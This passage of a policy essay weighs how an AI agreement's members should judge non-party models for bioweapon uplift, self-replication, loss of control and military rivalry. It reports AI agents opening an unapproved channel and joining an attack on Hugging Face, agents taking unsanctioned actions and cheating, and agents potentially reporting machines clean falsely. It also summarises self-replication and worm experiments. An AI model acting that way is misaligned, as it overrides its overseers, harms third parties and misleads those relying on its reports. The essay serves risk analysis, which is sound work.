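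The exercise produced plans, which someone would have to test and put into practice. In medicine, that means clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution, which a better model can speed up only so much. Pilz and colleagues doubt whether the effects of an agent designed with a weaker model could be cured, and their doubt concerns an earlier stage, the search for a treatment that works.

The best-known target for vaccine speed is the 100 Days Mission of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine development. The mission aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of a pandemic threat being recognised. For Covid-19, the first authorisation of a vaccine that had completed large trials came 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

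Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models starts when a leader's model gains a dangerous capability, while the 100-day vaccine target starts when someone recognises a particular pathogen. The lag is four months, or about 120 days, which is nearly three weeks longer than the target but far shorter than the time actually achieved for Covid-19.

Members can use the lag to make and stockpile vaccines against known pathogens before the non-party catches up. If the pathogen is new, they will usually not know what to vaccinate against until people fall ill, and by then the lag is over. A longer lag would give them time to prepare factories and more general treatments, but not to finish a vaccine against a pathogen that nobody had identified.

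The number of people infected before a vaccine is ready depends heavily on how fast the disease spreads in those 100 days. Suppose doctors recognise an outbreak when 100 people have caught the disease, and the total doubles every week. By day 100, about 2 million people will have caught it. If better models shorten vaccine development to 80 days, about 280,000 will have caught it by the time the vaccine is ready. If protective equipment and other simple measures instead slow the doubling time to two weeks, about 14,000 will have caught it by day 100. Manufacture and distribution would add delay in each case.

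Governments with access to the leaders are trying to use AI for defence. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to speed up work on medicines and vaccines. If such work succeeds, defences against disease will improve as the leaders' capability grows, but they will probably improve much less than that capability does, and too late to help with a new pathogen that spreads quickly.

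### A laboratory trial with novices

A fixed threshold also needs a value. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on where to set it for novices. It reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with the practical work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

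The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training but no technical guidance. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off.

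The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), against five without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

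So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they actually saw without AI, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

The other results lean slightly towards a benefit. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of that group grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

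Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn from watching than from text. But the models also often gave incorrect advice, according to a later analysis of the participants' conversations by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reported in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. A lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only barrier, which makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, since they may make fewer such mistakes.

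The trial was easier than a real attempt in several ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or link the separate tasks into one project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, whereas a determined attacker might spend months learning to use it well. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Although the models in the trial are old, its results are still useful to members judging a non-party. Open-weight models are generally about four months behind. If the same is true in biology, they matched the models in the trial by around the end of 2025, and the trial is fair evidence that the models non-parties could download then gave novices modest help at most. It is much weaker evidence about the models they can download now.

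Five people also completed the core tasks without any AI, so part of the danger in the first premise already exists. An absolute threshold for AI therefore has to specify how much help a model must add.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Developers have had to set thresholds without waiting for better trials. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1** covers known kinds of weapon. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
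- **CB-2** covers new kinds of weapon. A model reaches it if it can replace the scarce experts who are now the main barrier to developing them, so that a well-funded team no longer has to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. Later that month Anthropic (2026) reached the same conclusion about its newer model, Opus 5.5.

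The CB-1 judgement is partly a precaution, because Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having passed because it is generally more capable than earlier models the company already treated that way.

The caution arises because a model can do very well on virology questions and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks difficult questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments, compared with an average of 22% for human experts. But Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices who took the test with the help of AI scored only 28%, while the latest models at the time scored 55% to 61% on their own. The novices often failed to get the right answer from the models or did not recognise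 it.

Anthropic relied heavily on expert opinion for the CB-2 judgement. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1's help a median score of 2 out of 4, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. None of Anthropic's experts has yet given a model the top score, for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, and it made errors that only knowledgeable users caught.

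An outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part and that Anthropic published no independent assessment of this risk. The model may also fall only narrowly short. In June 2026, Anthropic called the same judgement about an earlier model, Mythos 5, "much less clear" than for previous models. According to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of part of that model's documentation, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

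Members who set C at CB-1 would probably have to class many non-parties as dangerous soon, if not already. In October 2026 Anthropic treated even Haiku 5.5, its small model for high-volume work, as having CB-1 capabilities. Haiku 5.5 did about as well as or better than the larger Sonnet 5 on four automated tests. Even Anthropic's best models would not yet meet a threshold set at CB-2.

A threshold at CB-1 may come too early, since the trial did not show that models already give novices significant help. But waiting for proof would mean acting after a capability had spread, and members cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

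### Specialised biological models

A non-party's skilled scientists may get more help from a specialised model than from a chatbot. Models trained on genetic sequences or protein structures can help design new biological molecules, and some, such as AlphaFold, need far less training compute than the leading general-purpose models. *Silicon meets DNA* reports that a fairly lightweight model can design toxins, or new viruses that infect bacteria, if its developers train it further on detailed biological data.

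Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have demonstrated the second of these. They used two models trained on genomes, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genetic sequences for viruses that attack bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked and killed *E. coli*. Such viruses do not infect people, but the result shows that a model can write a whole working genome.

A small general-purpose model can also be unusually good at one biological task. Haiku 5.5 did better than the far more capable Mythos 5.1 on the part of a test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. But it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences, so its advantage was narrow.

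These examples weaken any estimate of a state's biological capability that members base on a general lag or on the size of training runs. Members would also have to look at the data and laboratories the state uses.

Even with specialised models, someone still has to choose a sensible design goal, make the molecule and test it. These models are therefore most useful to teams that already include biologists, and they matter more for developing new kinds of weapon than for helping novices copy old ones.

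### Materials, equipment and screening

Kapoor and Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, accept that AI may lower some barriers to information, but argue that a biological attack also requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. Even without controlling AI, governments can make these harder to acquire. They can improve the screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, track dangerous substances, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in these defences. These measures help whether or not an attacker has used AI.

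A simple calculation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose an attempt has to pass five barriers, each of which stops half the attempts that reach it, so about 3% succeed. A model that removes one barrier doubles the success rate to about 6%, and most attempts still fail. If screening then adds a barrier that stops nine attempts out of ten, the rate falls to about 0.6%, well below the original 3%.

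Barriers that make attacks less likely to succeed would also lower the total risk when there are many holders. If better barriers cut each holder's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.01%, the yearly risk from 1,000 holders would fall from 63% to about 10%. Members would get almost the same reduction by cutting the number of holders from 1,000 to 100, but that may be impossible once a model is public.

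Screening DNA orders also has weaknesses. Anthropic found that its models could design genetic sequences that got past certain screening criteria, though not reliably, and it doubts that its test is a good guide to whether the designs would work. The protection may therefore depend somewhat on how good the attacker's model is. It also depends on how many suppliers take part. The United States introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in 2026, but a company in a state outside the agreement may not have to check its customers. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a machine. That would need much wider cooperation than domestic rules do.

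Kapoor and Narayanan also think that limiting access to AI gains very little time. They put the gap between frontier and publicly available models at a few months at most, and warn that a single breakthrough in cheaper training could undo a policy that relies on that gap. Their alternative needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they admit that the American government has been poor at providing these. Until governments carry out that alternative, the first premise will still be true of society.

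The objection does not support a relative threshold, because these measures do not require a lead. They justify a higher value of C once members have checked that they work.

### Governments and groups

The number of people who can use a non-party's model matters as much as its capability. A government that keeps its best model secret may be one holder, or a few if several agencies have access. If it lets a company release the same model, thousands of people can use it, including people inside member states. In the earlier illustration, going from 10 holders to 1,000 raised the yearly risk from 1% to 63%, with no change in anyone's AI.

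A government also has reasons not to use biological weapons, since it could face retaliation and a contagious disease could spread to its own population. If it already employs weapons experts, a model at the CB-1 level adds little. A model at the CB-2 level could add more, by doing the work of specialists the government has been unable to recruit.

Deterrence works only if a government expects others to trace an attack back to it. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the American Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense believes that methods of tracing biological attacks have improved since the anthrax attacks of 2001 but are not fully ready. Fear of retaliation also does little to prevent accidents. A state that uses AI to expand its research on dangerous pathogens could accidentally cause an outbreak, and laboratory leaks are not uncommon.

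Small groups are harder to deter than states because some have no territory to lose and their members may be willing to die. They are also the most likely to lack expertise, so help at the CB-1 level could make the greatest difference to them. Members of the agreement can still press the non-party's government to keep dangerous models from being released or stolen. That government has some reason to agree, even if it rejects the rest of the agreement, because a group could use the same model against its population.

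Members could therefore apply an absolute threshold near CB-1 to models that a non-party releases or fails to protect from theft. For models that the non-party's government keeps secret, CB-2 is the more useful level, and members would also need evidence about its weapons programme and intentions.

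## Autonomous replication and loss of control

Developers in a state outside the agreement could build a system that they cannot control, even if their government has no wish to harm anyone and the members have good evidence of that. *Loss of control* means that an AI system pursues goals nobody intended, and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. AISI regards the extreme case, in which humanity loses control of very powerful systems, as hypothetical and uncertain, but it tests models for the abilities that such a case would require.

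One of these abilities is *autonomous replication*, in which a system gets the resources it needs and runs copies of itself on other computers without human help. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) also requires that the system can keep copying itself and can do so in different computing environments.

Replication and loss of control can occur separately. A system that has copied itself may still be under control if its owner can delete every copy, and a system that never leaves its data centre is out of control if nobody there can correct it.

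### Why good intentions are not enough

Evidence about a government's intentions is less useful to members for judging the risk of loss of control than for judging the risk of a biological attack, because a mistake alone can cause loss of control, while an attack needs someone willing to carry it out.

The non-party's government has a strong reason to be careful, since its own networks would probably suffer first. Whether care is enough depends on how well its developers understand their systems, and developers rushing to catch up have less time to test them. Pilz and colleagues expect accidents to become more likely as more developers gain the ability to train dangerous models, because coordination among them gets harder.

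If a company in the non-party state releases its model's weights, the government's intentions matter even less, because anyone can then run a copy and instruct it to spread. The experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about AI going out of control on its own than about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques.

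### Copying itself and gaining power

Warnings about escaped AI often treat two abilities as one, though they call for different thresholds. The level of capability an AI system needs to copy itself and keep running is mostly fixed, because the system needs computers it can rent or break into, and those remain available when a developer in a member state trains a better model. Members can reduce the supply by securing devices, but until they do, an absolute threshold is the right test for this ability.

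A system's ability to gain power against active opposition depends on how capable that opposition is. A system that could outmanoeuvre every company and government today might fail against the same organisations in ten years, when they have much better AI of their own. The threshold adjusted for defences is therefore the right test here, and the leaders' systems count towards those defences if the leaders actually use them.

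Self-copying software that cannot seize power may still do a lot of damage. AISI describes outcomes ranging from a minor annoyance, like a persistent spam bot, to costly cyber attacks.

### Tests of replication

AISI has the longest series of measurements. Its benchmark, RepliBench, breaks replication into parts, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider, and tests each part in a simplified setting. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a subset of 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%.

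AISI nevertheless thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions at that time. The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. In a real attempt, a model would also have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. If it had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

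Newer experiments have combined the stages. In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American group that studies AI risks, reported that models could break into a computer, install a working model there and use it to attack the next computer. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) gives success rates of 81% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Both installed an open-weight Qwen model because their own parameters are not public. A small Qwen model that runs on a single high-end graphics processor copied itself in 33% of tests. In one run, after a single prompt, it spread across computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

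Palisade had planted the security flaws and told the agents which machines to attack. It also built a simulator that extrapolates from these results to a world with unlimited targets of the same kind. In that simulation, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Palisade calls this an upper limit. The size of the models would be a further obstacle in real company networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be very conspicuous.

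A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) described a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. Older worms exploited flaws chosen in advance, so defenders could stop them by repairing those flaws. This worm used an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each target, and ran the model on computers it had already taken over. It did not depend on a commercial AI service, so no developer could cut off its access to the model.

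*Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) reports that the worm used a 2025 model that fitted on one data-centre graphics chip. The worm found about 80% of the flaws, exploited about 53% of those it found, and copied itself after 88% of those exploits, so about 37% of full attacks succeeded. Copies can also retry machines that resisted earlier attempts. Three attempts would have a 75% chance of at least one success if they were independent, but this is unlikely on a well-maintained machine, since whatever stopped one copy will usually stop the next. The researchers had also given the worm purpose-built tools, including some for copying itself.

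These two experiments are evidence for an absolute threshold. Both used small open-weight models well behind those of the leaders. The leaders' better models offered no protection because nobody had used them to defend the targets.

### Small models on cheap devices

An escaped AI system without a data centre would have to run on whatever machines it could find. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested this on cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes. They found that a model with 9 billion parameters could set up a working AI model on eight of nine types of hardware.

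Spreading was harder. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes a test on eight simulated devices with a deliberately open connection. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test could finish the sequence by itself. At 744 billion parameters, GLM-5.2 is far too large for such a device, so it ran elsewhere and installed a much smaller model on each one. No model small enough to run on the devices can yet complete the sequence.

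Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would reach GLM-5.2's level on this test by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. They thought small self-copying systems might be possible soon afterwards. The estimate rests on simplified tests with some security steps removed, so self-copying on real devices could take longer to become possible.

Members who set C for replication therefore need to watch the best small models. A non-party's largest model could be years behind the leaders', but that matters little if someone there can train or download a small model that passes the threshold. Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less, which suggests that small models may be able to replicate fairly soon after frontier models can.

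In all of these experiments, researchers told the models to spread, so the results measure ability, not inclination. By late 2025, AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) found that models with identical success at replication can pose very different risks in realistic use, and that pressure on an agent's survival may override its training to behave well. The replication score of a non-party's model is therefore a poor guide to whether the model would escape by accident, but a better guide to what a person could deliberately make it do.

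### A system a year behind

Suppose a system about as capable as the leaders' models of a year ago escapes from a laboratory in a state outside the agreement and can use only badly secured household devices. It starts on 100 devices and doubles that number every five days, in line with Zhou and Freeman's expectation that such a system might take days to double. If nobody removes it, it will be on about 400,000 devices after two months.

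Whether the number keeps growing depends on how fast people clean the devices. The table gives the result for different cleaning rates, assuming the system does not run out of new devices.

| Share of infected devices cleaned each day | Effect on their number |
|---|---|
| 0% | Doubles every 5 days |
| 5% | Doubles every 8 days |
| 10% | Doubles every 21 days |
| 13% | Stays about the same |
| 20% | Halves every 8 days |
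| 30% | Halves every 3 days |

The leaders' models could help by identifying infected devices and writing software to clean them. But somebody has to run that software on equipment belonging to hundreds of thousands of households, many of which have never installed an update. Having a five-year lead instead of a one-year lead makes little difference to this step. Even at 20% a day, clearing 400,000 devices down to the last one would take about five months.

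The system would have much more trouble gaining power. Tom's Hardware reports that in Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 26 billion parameters needed 15 television boxes to run, and together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.) If the escaped system ran at the same speed, 400,000 devices could run about 27,000 copies, each needing a month to produce a million tokens. The leaders could run better models thousands of times faster. The escaped system would probably lose any contest that depends on quick planning, such as an attack on a bank's network.

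It could therefore cross an absolute threshold for replication but remain far below the level needed to overpower the members. The example assumes, however, that the system stays on household devices and does not improve itself or build better successors.

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, considered a richer population of self-replicating AIs in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). The population would need income, chips and the ability to survive attempts to shut it down. METR found no decisive barrier that would stop it from growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers. For example, METR calculated that capturing 5% of the proceeds of one common kind of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

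Figures Clark cites imply that an H100, a widely used AI chip, rented for about $17,000 a year in mid-2026. An income of $300 million would therefore rent about 18,000 of them for a year. That is far more computing power than television boxes would provide, but still small compared with the leaders' largest clusters, which may contain hundreds of thousands of chips.

METR's illustration also depends on how the system compares with others. A system a year behind the leaders would have to deceive companies whose fraud detection uses newer models, while competing with criminals who use newer models too. It might still earn enough to survive, but the leaders' progress should make a 5% share harder to get. An absolute threshold can therefore indicate when a self-sustaining population becomes possible, but the population's likely size depends partly on how far the system is behind the leaders.

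### Whether leaders could contain it

The leaders' greater computing power is the simplest reason to think they could contain a weaker system. They can run more copies of a better model and use many of them to monitor for signs of an outbreak. Clark suggests that people may need to release defensive agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells. If the escaped system came from an open-weight model, the leaders could also study the same model and find its weaknesses.

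Early warning is another advantage. Pilz and colleagues expect the ability to evade human control to appear first in the models of the largest investors. Leaders who test for it would have a year to learn what such a system can do before a non-party a year behind could build one.

Weak systems may also reveal that they have goals of their own. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that such a system might act before it has much chance of success, because it expects its developer to replace it, overestimates its abilities, or wants something short of taking over the world. A failed attempt would do some harm, but it would show defenders what to prepare for. This helps only if developers report such attempts, which a non-party has no obligation to do.

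The same post also raises the familiar objection that an attacker needs only one weak point. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, develops a stronger version in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. Byrnes allows that careful developers may have learned to control their AGIs, and asks whether those systems could protect everyone from an AGI that somebody else built carelessly.

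He is doubtful, for reasons that have little to do with which system is more intelligent. Destruction is usually easier than protection. An AGI that does not need people can start a pandemic or wreck the food supply without losing anything it values, whereas the defenders have to keep billions of people alive. Unlike an escaped system, the defenders also have to obey laws and get permission, and they may restrict their own AGI because they do not fully trust it.

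Byrnes's argument is convincing for harms that are easy to cause and hard to undo. It also explains why Pilz and colleagues are more hopeful about defensive models in software than in biology. It is weaker on who ends up in control. A system that released a pathogen from a network of television boxes might kill many people and still lose its devices when survivors cleaned or unplugged them. That would be little comfort to members who want to avoid the deaths. The strategy-stealing argument has the same weakness.

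Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a lead in AI development only delays the danger from other actors. He expects weaker and weaker actors, with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power, to become able to build an AGI that destroys the world, because graphics chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He estimates very roughly that five other actors will have this ability two years after the first does. Restraint by all the strongest developers would also only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stopped everywhere.

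Measurements of falling compute requirements support Yudkowsky's claim that the capability spreads, but they don't show whether he is right that a newcomer's AGI could destroy a world in which others already have stronger ones. He expects that nobody will have a strong system that is safe to use, in which case the leaders could not use theirs for defense. He does think that a developer with a safe and powerful system could use it to stop everyone else from building a lethal one. His argument therefore allows for a lead to be useful, but only if the leader can trust its system and uses the lead to prevent dangerous projects instead of waiting to defend against them.

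Toner has a different reason for leaving AI takeover out of her case for adaptation buffers. Societies have long dealt with new technologies that put more powerful tools into the wrong hands, and have usually adapted, but they have no experience of machines more capable than people. She is therefore much less confident that adaptation would work. Her caution is less relevant to the self-copying systems in present tests, which resemble computer worms. Security staff have dealt with worms for decades, and many of the same defences apply. But she is right that past adaptation is little guide to a system that could outthink its opponents.

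### Whether leaders can trust their own systems

The case for containment assumes that the leaders' systems will do what the leaders want. This assumption is easy to overlook when the attacker is a criminal with a chatbot, because the leaders' own models seem safe by comparison. For loss of control, the leaders' models may be the more dangerous ones. If the danger comes from high capability, the leaders will face it before any non-party does, in the systems they want to use for defence. Pilz and colleagues warn that models of a given performance might become "inherently uncontrollable", and advise governments to prepare ways of restricting the spread of such models before they appear, but this would not help leaders who already had one.

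The earlier notation, in which L is the leaders' best system and N the non-party's, can represent this. Let T(t) be the capability of the best system that the leaders trust to act in their defence at time t. T can equal L but cannot exceed it. The lead available for defence is then:

T(t) − N(t)

Suppose the leaders are a year ahead of a non-party but trust only models they have tested and used for a year. Their best trusted model is then only as capable as the non-party's best model, so they have no lead in defence.

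An incident in July 2026 gave leaders a practical reason for doubt. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on cyber tasks, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's investigation found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. This was the break-in whose records Hugging Face's staff examined with GLM-5.2. METR thought the agents acted mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to seize power, but nobody had authorised them to attack a real company.

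AISI had a similar problem during a routine cyber test, when it found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Discussing METR's work on the risk that agents inside AI companies start unauthorised operations, Robert Wiblin suggests that the motive comes from training, where developers reward models for solving problems by any means they can find, or for convincing people that they have. He says models given a very hard problem often look for a way to cheat.

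Defensive work has some of the same features as these tests. An agent hunting for an escaped system would need broad access to other people's networks, permission to act quickly and a measure of success, which it might try to cheat, for example by reporting a machine as clean instead of doing the harder work of cleaning it.

The incident also weakens the argument from numbers. Ten thousand copies of a trustworthy model are a great advantage, but copies of the same model tend to share its faults. If one copy in a hundred misbehaved independently, the other 99 could watch it, but if the same circumstances lead most copies to misbehave together, running more of them makes the failure larger. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects more generally that plans that set AI systems against one another will fail once those systems can coordinate. The leaders could use models from several developers, which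 should reduce shared faults, although similar training methods may produce similar faults.

Leaders can also give defensive systems less freedom. A model that only searches code for flaws, and leaves every change to a human reviewer, can do only limited harm. But human review takes time. In the example of the household devices, holding the number at 400,000 would mean cleaning about 52,000 a day. At five minutes per approval, this would take about 540 people working eight hours every day. Reviewers could instead approve the cleaning software once and let it run, which would be far quicker, but a mistake in the software would then reach every device.

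### Slowing down for safety

Those in the lead may have to slow down to test their systems if they want to trust them, which lets a state outside the agreement catch up even without a full halt. Clark reports that about 1,300 employees of AI companies, including the chief scientists of several, issued a statement asking the American government to support international work on ways to pace the development of automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

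A shorter lead can leave the members better defended. Suppose again that they are twelve months ahead and trust only models that are at least a year old. If they spend three months testing their best model and find good reason to trust it, their total lead falls to nine months, but the lead they can use for defence rises from nothing to nine months. Under a relative threshold based on the best systems, the members would appear less safe, even though their defences would be much stronger.

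The testing might instead show that the best model is unsafe, or fail to settle whether it is safe. The leaders' best system would then be nine months ahead of the non-party's, but they could not use it, and the best system they could use would still be level with the non-party's. They would have avoided relying on a dangerous model for defence, but they would need to prevent the non-party's system from escaping or depend on defences that need no advanced AI.

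## Military rivalry and dangers that come from parity itself

A pathogen or a self-copying program can do harm no matter how good its victims' AI is. The result of a battle between two armed forces that both rely on AI depends much more on whose systems are better, so how far a state is behind the leaders in AI is a sensible measure of the danger it poses in direct contests.

Pilz and colleagues call such contests *zero-sum competition*, in which a system is valuable only if it outperforms an opponent's. In automated trading, for example, a slightly faster program can exploit small price differences before anyone else does. They expect leaders to keep dominating such fields even if their models are only marginally better. Their examples are commercial, but air combat and jamming enemy radar seem to work similarly.

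Suppose drones from two sides meet in single duels, and the better side wins 55% of them. That side has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 duels, and over 99.9% of winning most of 1,001. If both sides' drones improve greatly but the better side still wins 55% of duels, these chances don't change. An outsider's drones could therefore be good enough to have beaten any air force five years ago and still pose little threat to members with newer drones.

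However, the outsider may not fight that way. It can build twice as many drones, attack a weaker neighbour, or target a member's power grid instead of its air force. Its inferior systems make it less dangerous only in contests where the members can use their better ones.

### Sabotage for rivals, denial for terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider what would happen if one state gained a decisive lead by developing *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that had it alone might find all its rivals' nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build defences that could stop any missile. Hendrycks and colleagues call the worst outcome a *strategic monopoly*, in which nuclear deterrence no longer protects anyone else.

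Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act before that happens. A state's superintelligence would endanger its rivals even if the state kept control of it, and would endanger everyone if it did not. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project either way, and a state that knows this has a reason not to begin. The paper calls this standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The threatened measures escalate from spying and covert tampering with training runs to open cyber attacks on data centres, missile strikes and, finally, attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

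Hendrycks and colleagues treat terrorists and small pariah states differently because threats may not restrain them. They aim to stop these groups from getting dangerous capabilities by tracking AI chips, guarding model parameters against theft and blocking misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure, so they don't rely on better models elsewhere to offset the spread of weaker ones.

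The strategy uses a relative test for rival powers and an absolute test for terrorists. An American project alarms China because of how far ahead it could put the United States, and the same system would be less alarming if both countries had it. But a model that gives a terrorist group an expert virologist's abilities is dangerous even if it is three years old. Members of an agreement could apply both tests to the same non-party, using the relative one to judge the balance of power and the absolute one to judge any model it releases.

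Loss of control doesn't fit this division neatly. It is one of the two reasons for sabotaging a rival, but a state can lose control of its AI without being ahead of anyone.

### Whether threats of sabotage would work

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), a MIRI essay that does not represent the whole institute's views, David Abecassis checks the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds three main problems.

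Rivals may not be able to tell when a state has crossed the threshold that would justify sabotage. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as that threshold. Abecassis objects that progress toward it may be so gradual that no single step would justify an attack, and that events after it might move too fast for a rival to respond. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept them. Abecassis considers this circular, because rivals need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

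The other two problems are that sabotage probably only delays a project, and that a state that hopes for world dominance, or fears a rival's, may accept losing a few months. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. The example shows that vague threats can deter, but it doesn't solve the problem of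 detection, because a state could automate its research without outsiders knowing, while a power grid failure is obvious to everyone.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat of sabotage may give a state little reason to stop its project, since giving the project up loses it just as surely as having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state determined to race would still have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Their reply is a better argument for sabotage as a way to gain time than as a deterrent.

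Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough probabilities on the main steps, using American development and Chinese sabotage as the example:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (70%).
- China then delays American development by at least six months through sabotage (60%).
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

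Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. The figures are personal judgements, and the steps are not fully independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate. Even so, someone can think each step is more likely than not and still doubt that all of them will happen.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because other states can monitor these. This would be an absolute threshold, set at a fixed level, even though part of his worry is that one state will get too far ahead of another.

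### Parity as restraint and as danger

Delaney argues that no particular level of AI would give one country supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap between countries. If China's systems stay nearly as good as America's, China is unlikely to be at America's mercy and has no need to attack. On this view, parity restrains both sides. Arms control has relied on similar reasoning, as when the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that neither could expect to escape retaliation.

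Parity can also encourage both sides to race. When two states are evenly matched, each can hope to win and has reason to fear losing, so both may accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might tolerate a chance of 10% or more of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. They contrast this with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

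Whether parity is dangerous depends largely on whether a small lead stays small. Two states with secure nuclear arsenals can tolerate a difference of a few warheads because either could still retaliate. But if a one-month lead in automating AI research could grow into a lead of years, evenly matched states have the most reason to rush.

A state that is far behind can also be dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country such as Russia, with a weak AI industry, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A relative threshold that covers only states close to the leaders would miss this danger. Capping the members' systems should reduce it, since the outsider would have less reason to expect to be dominated. But the cap also makes it easier for a stronger outsider to overtake the members.

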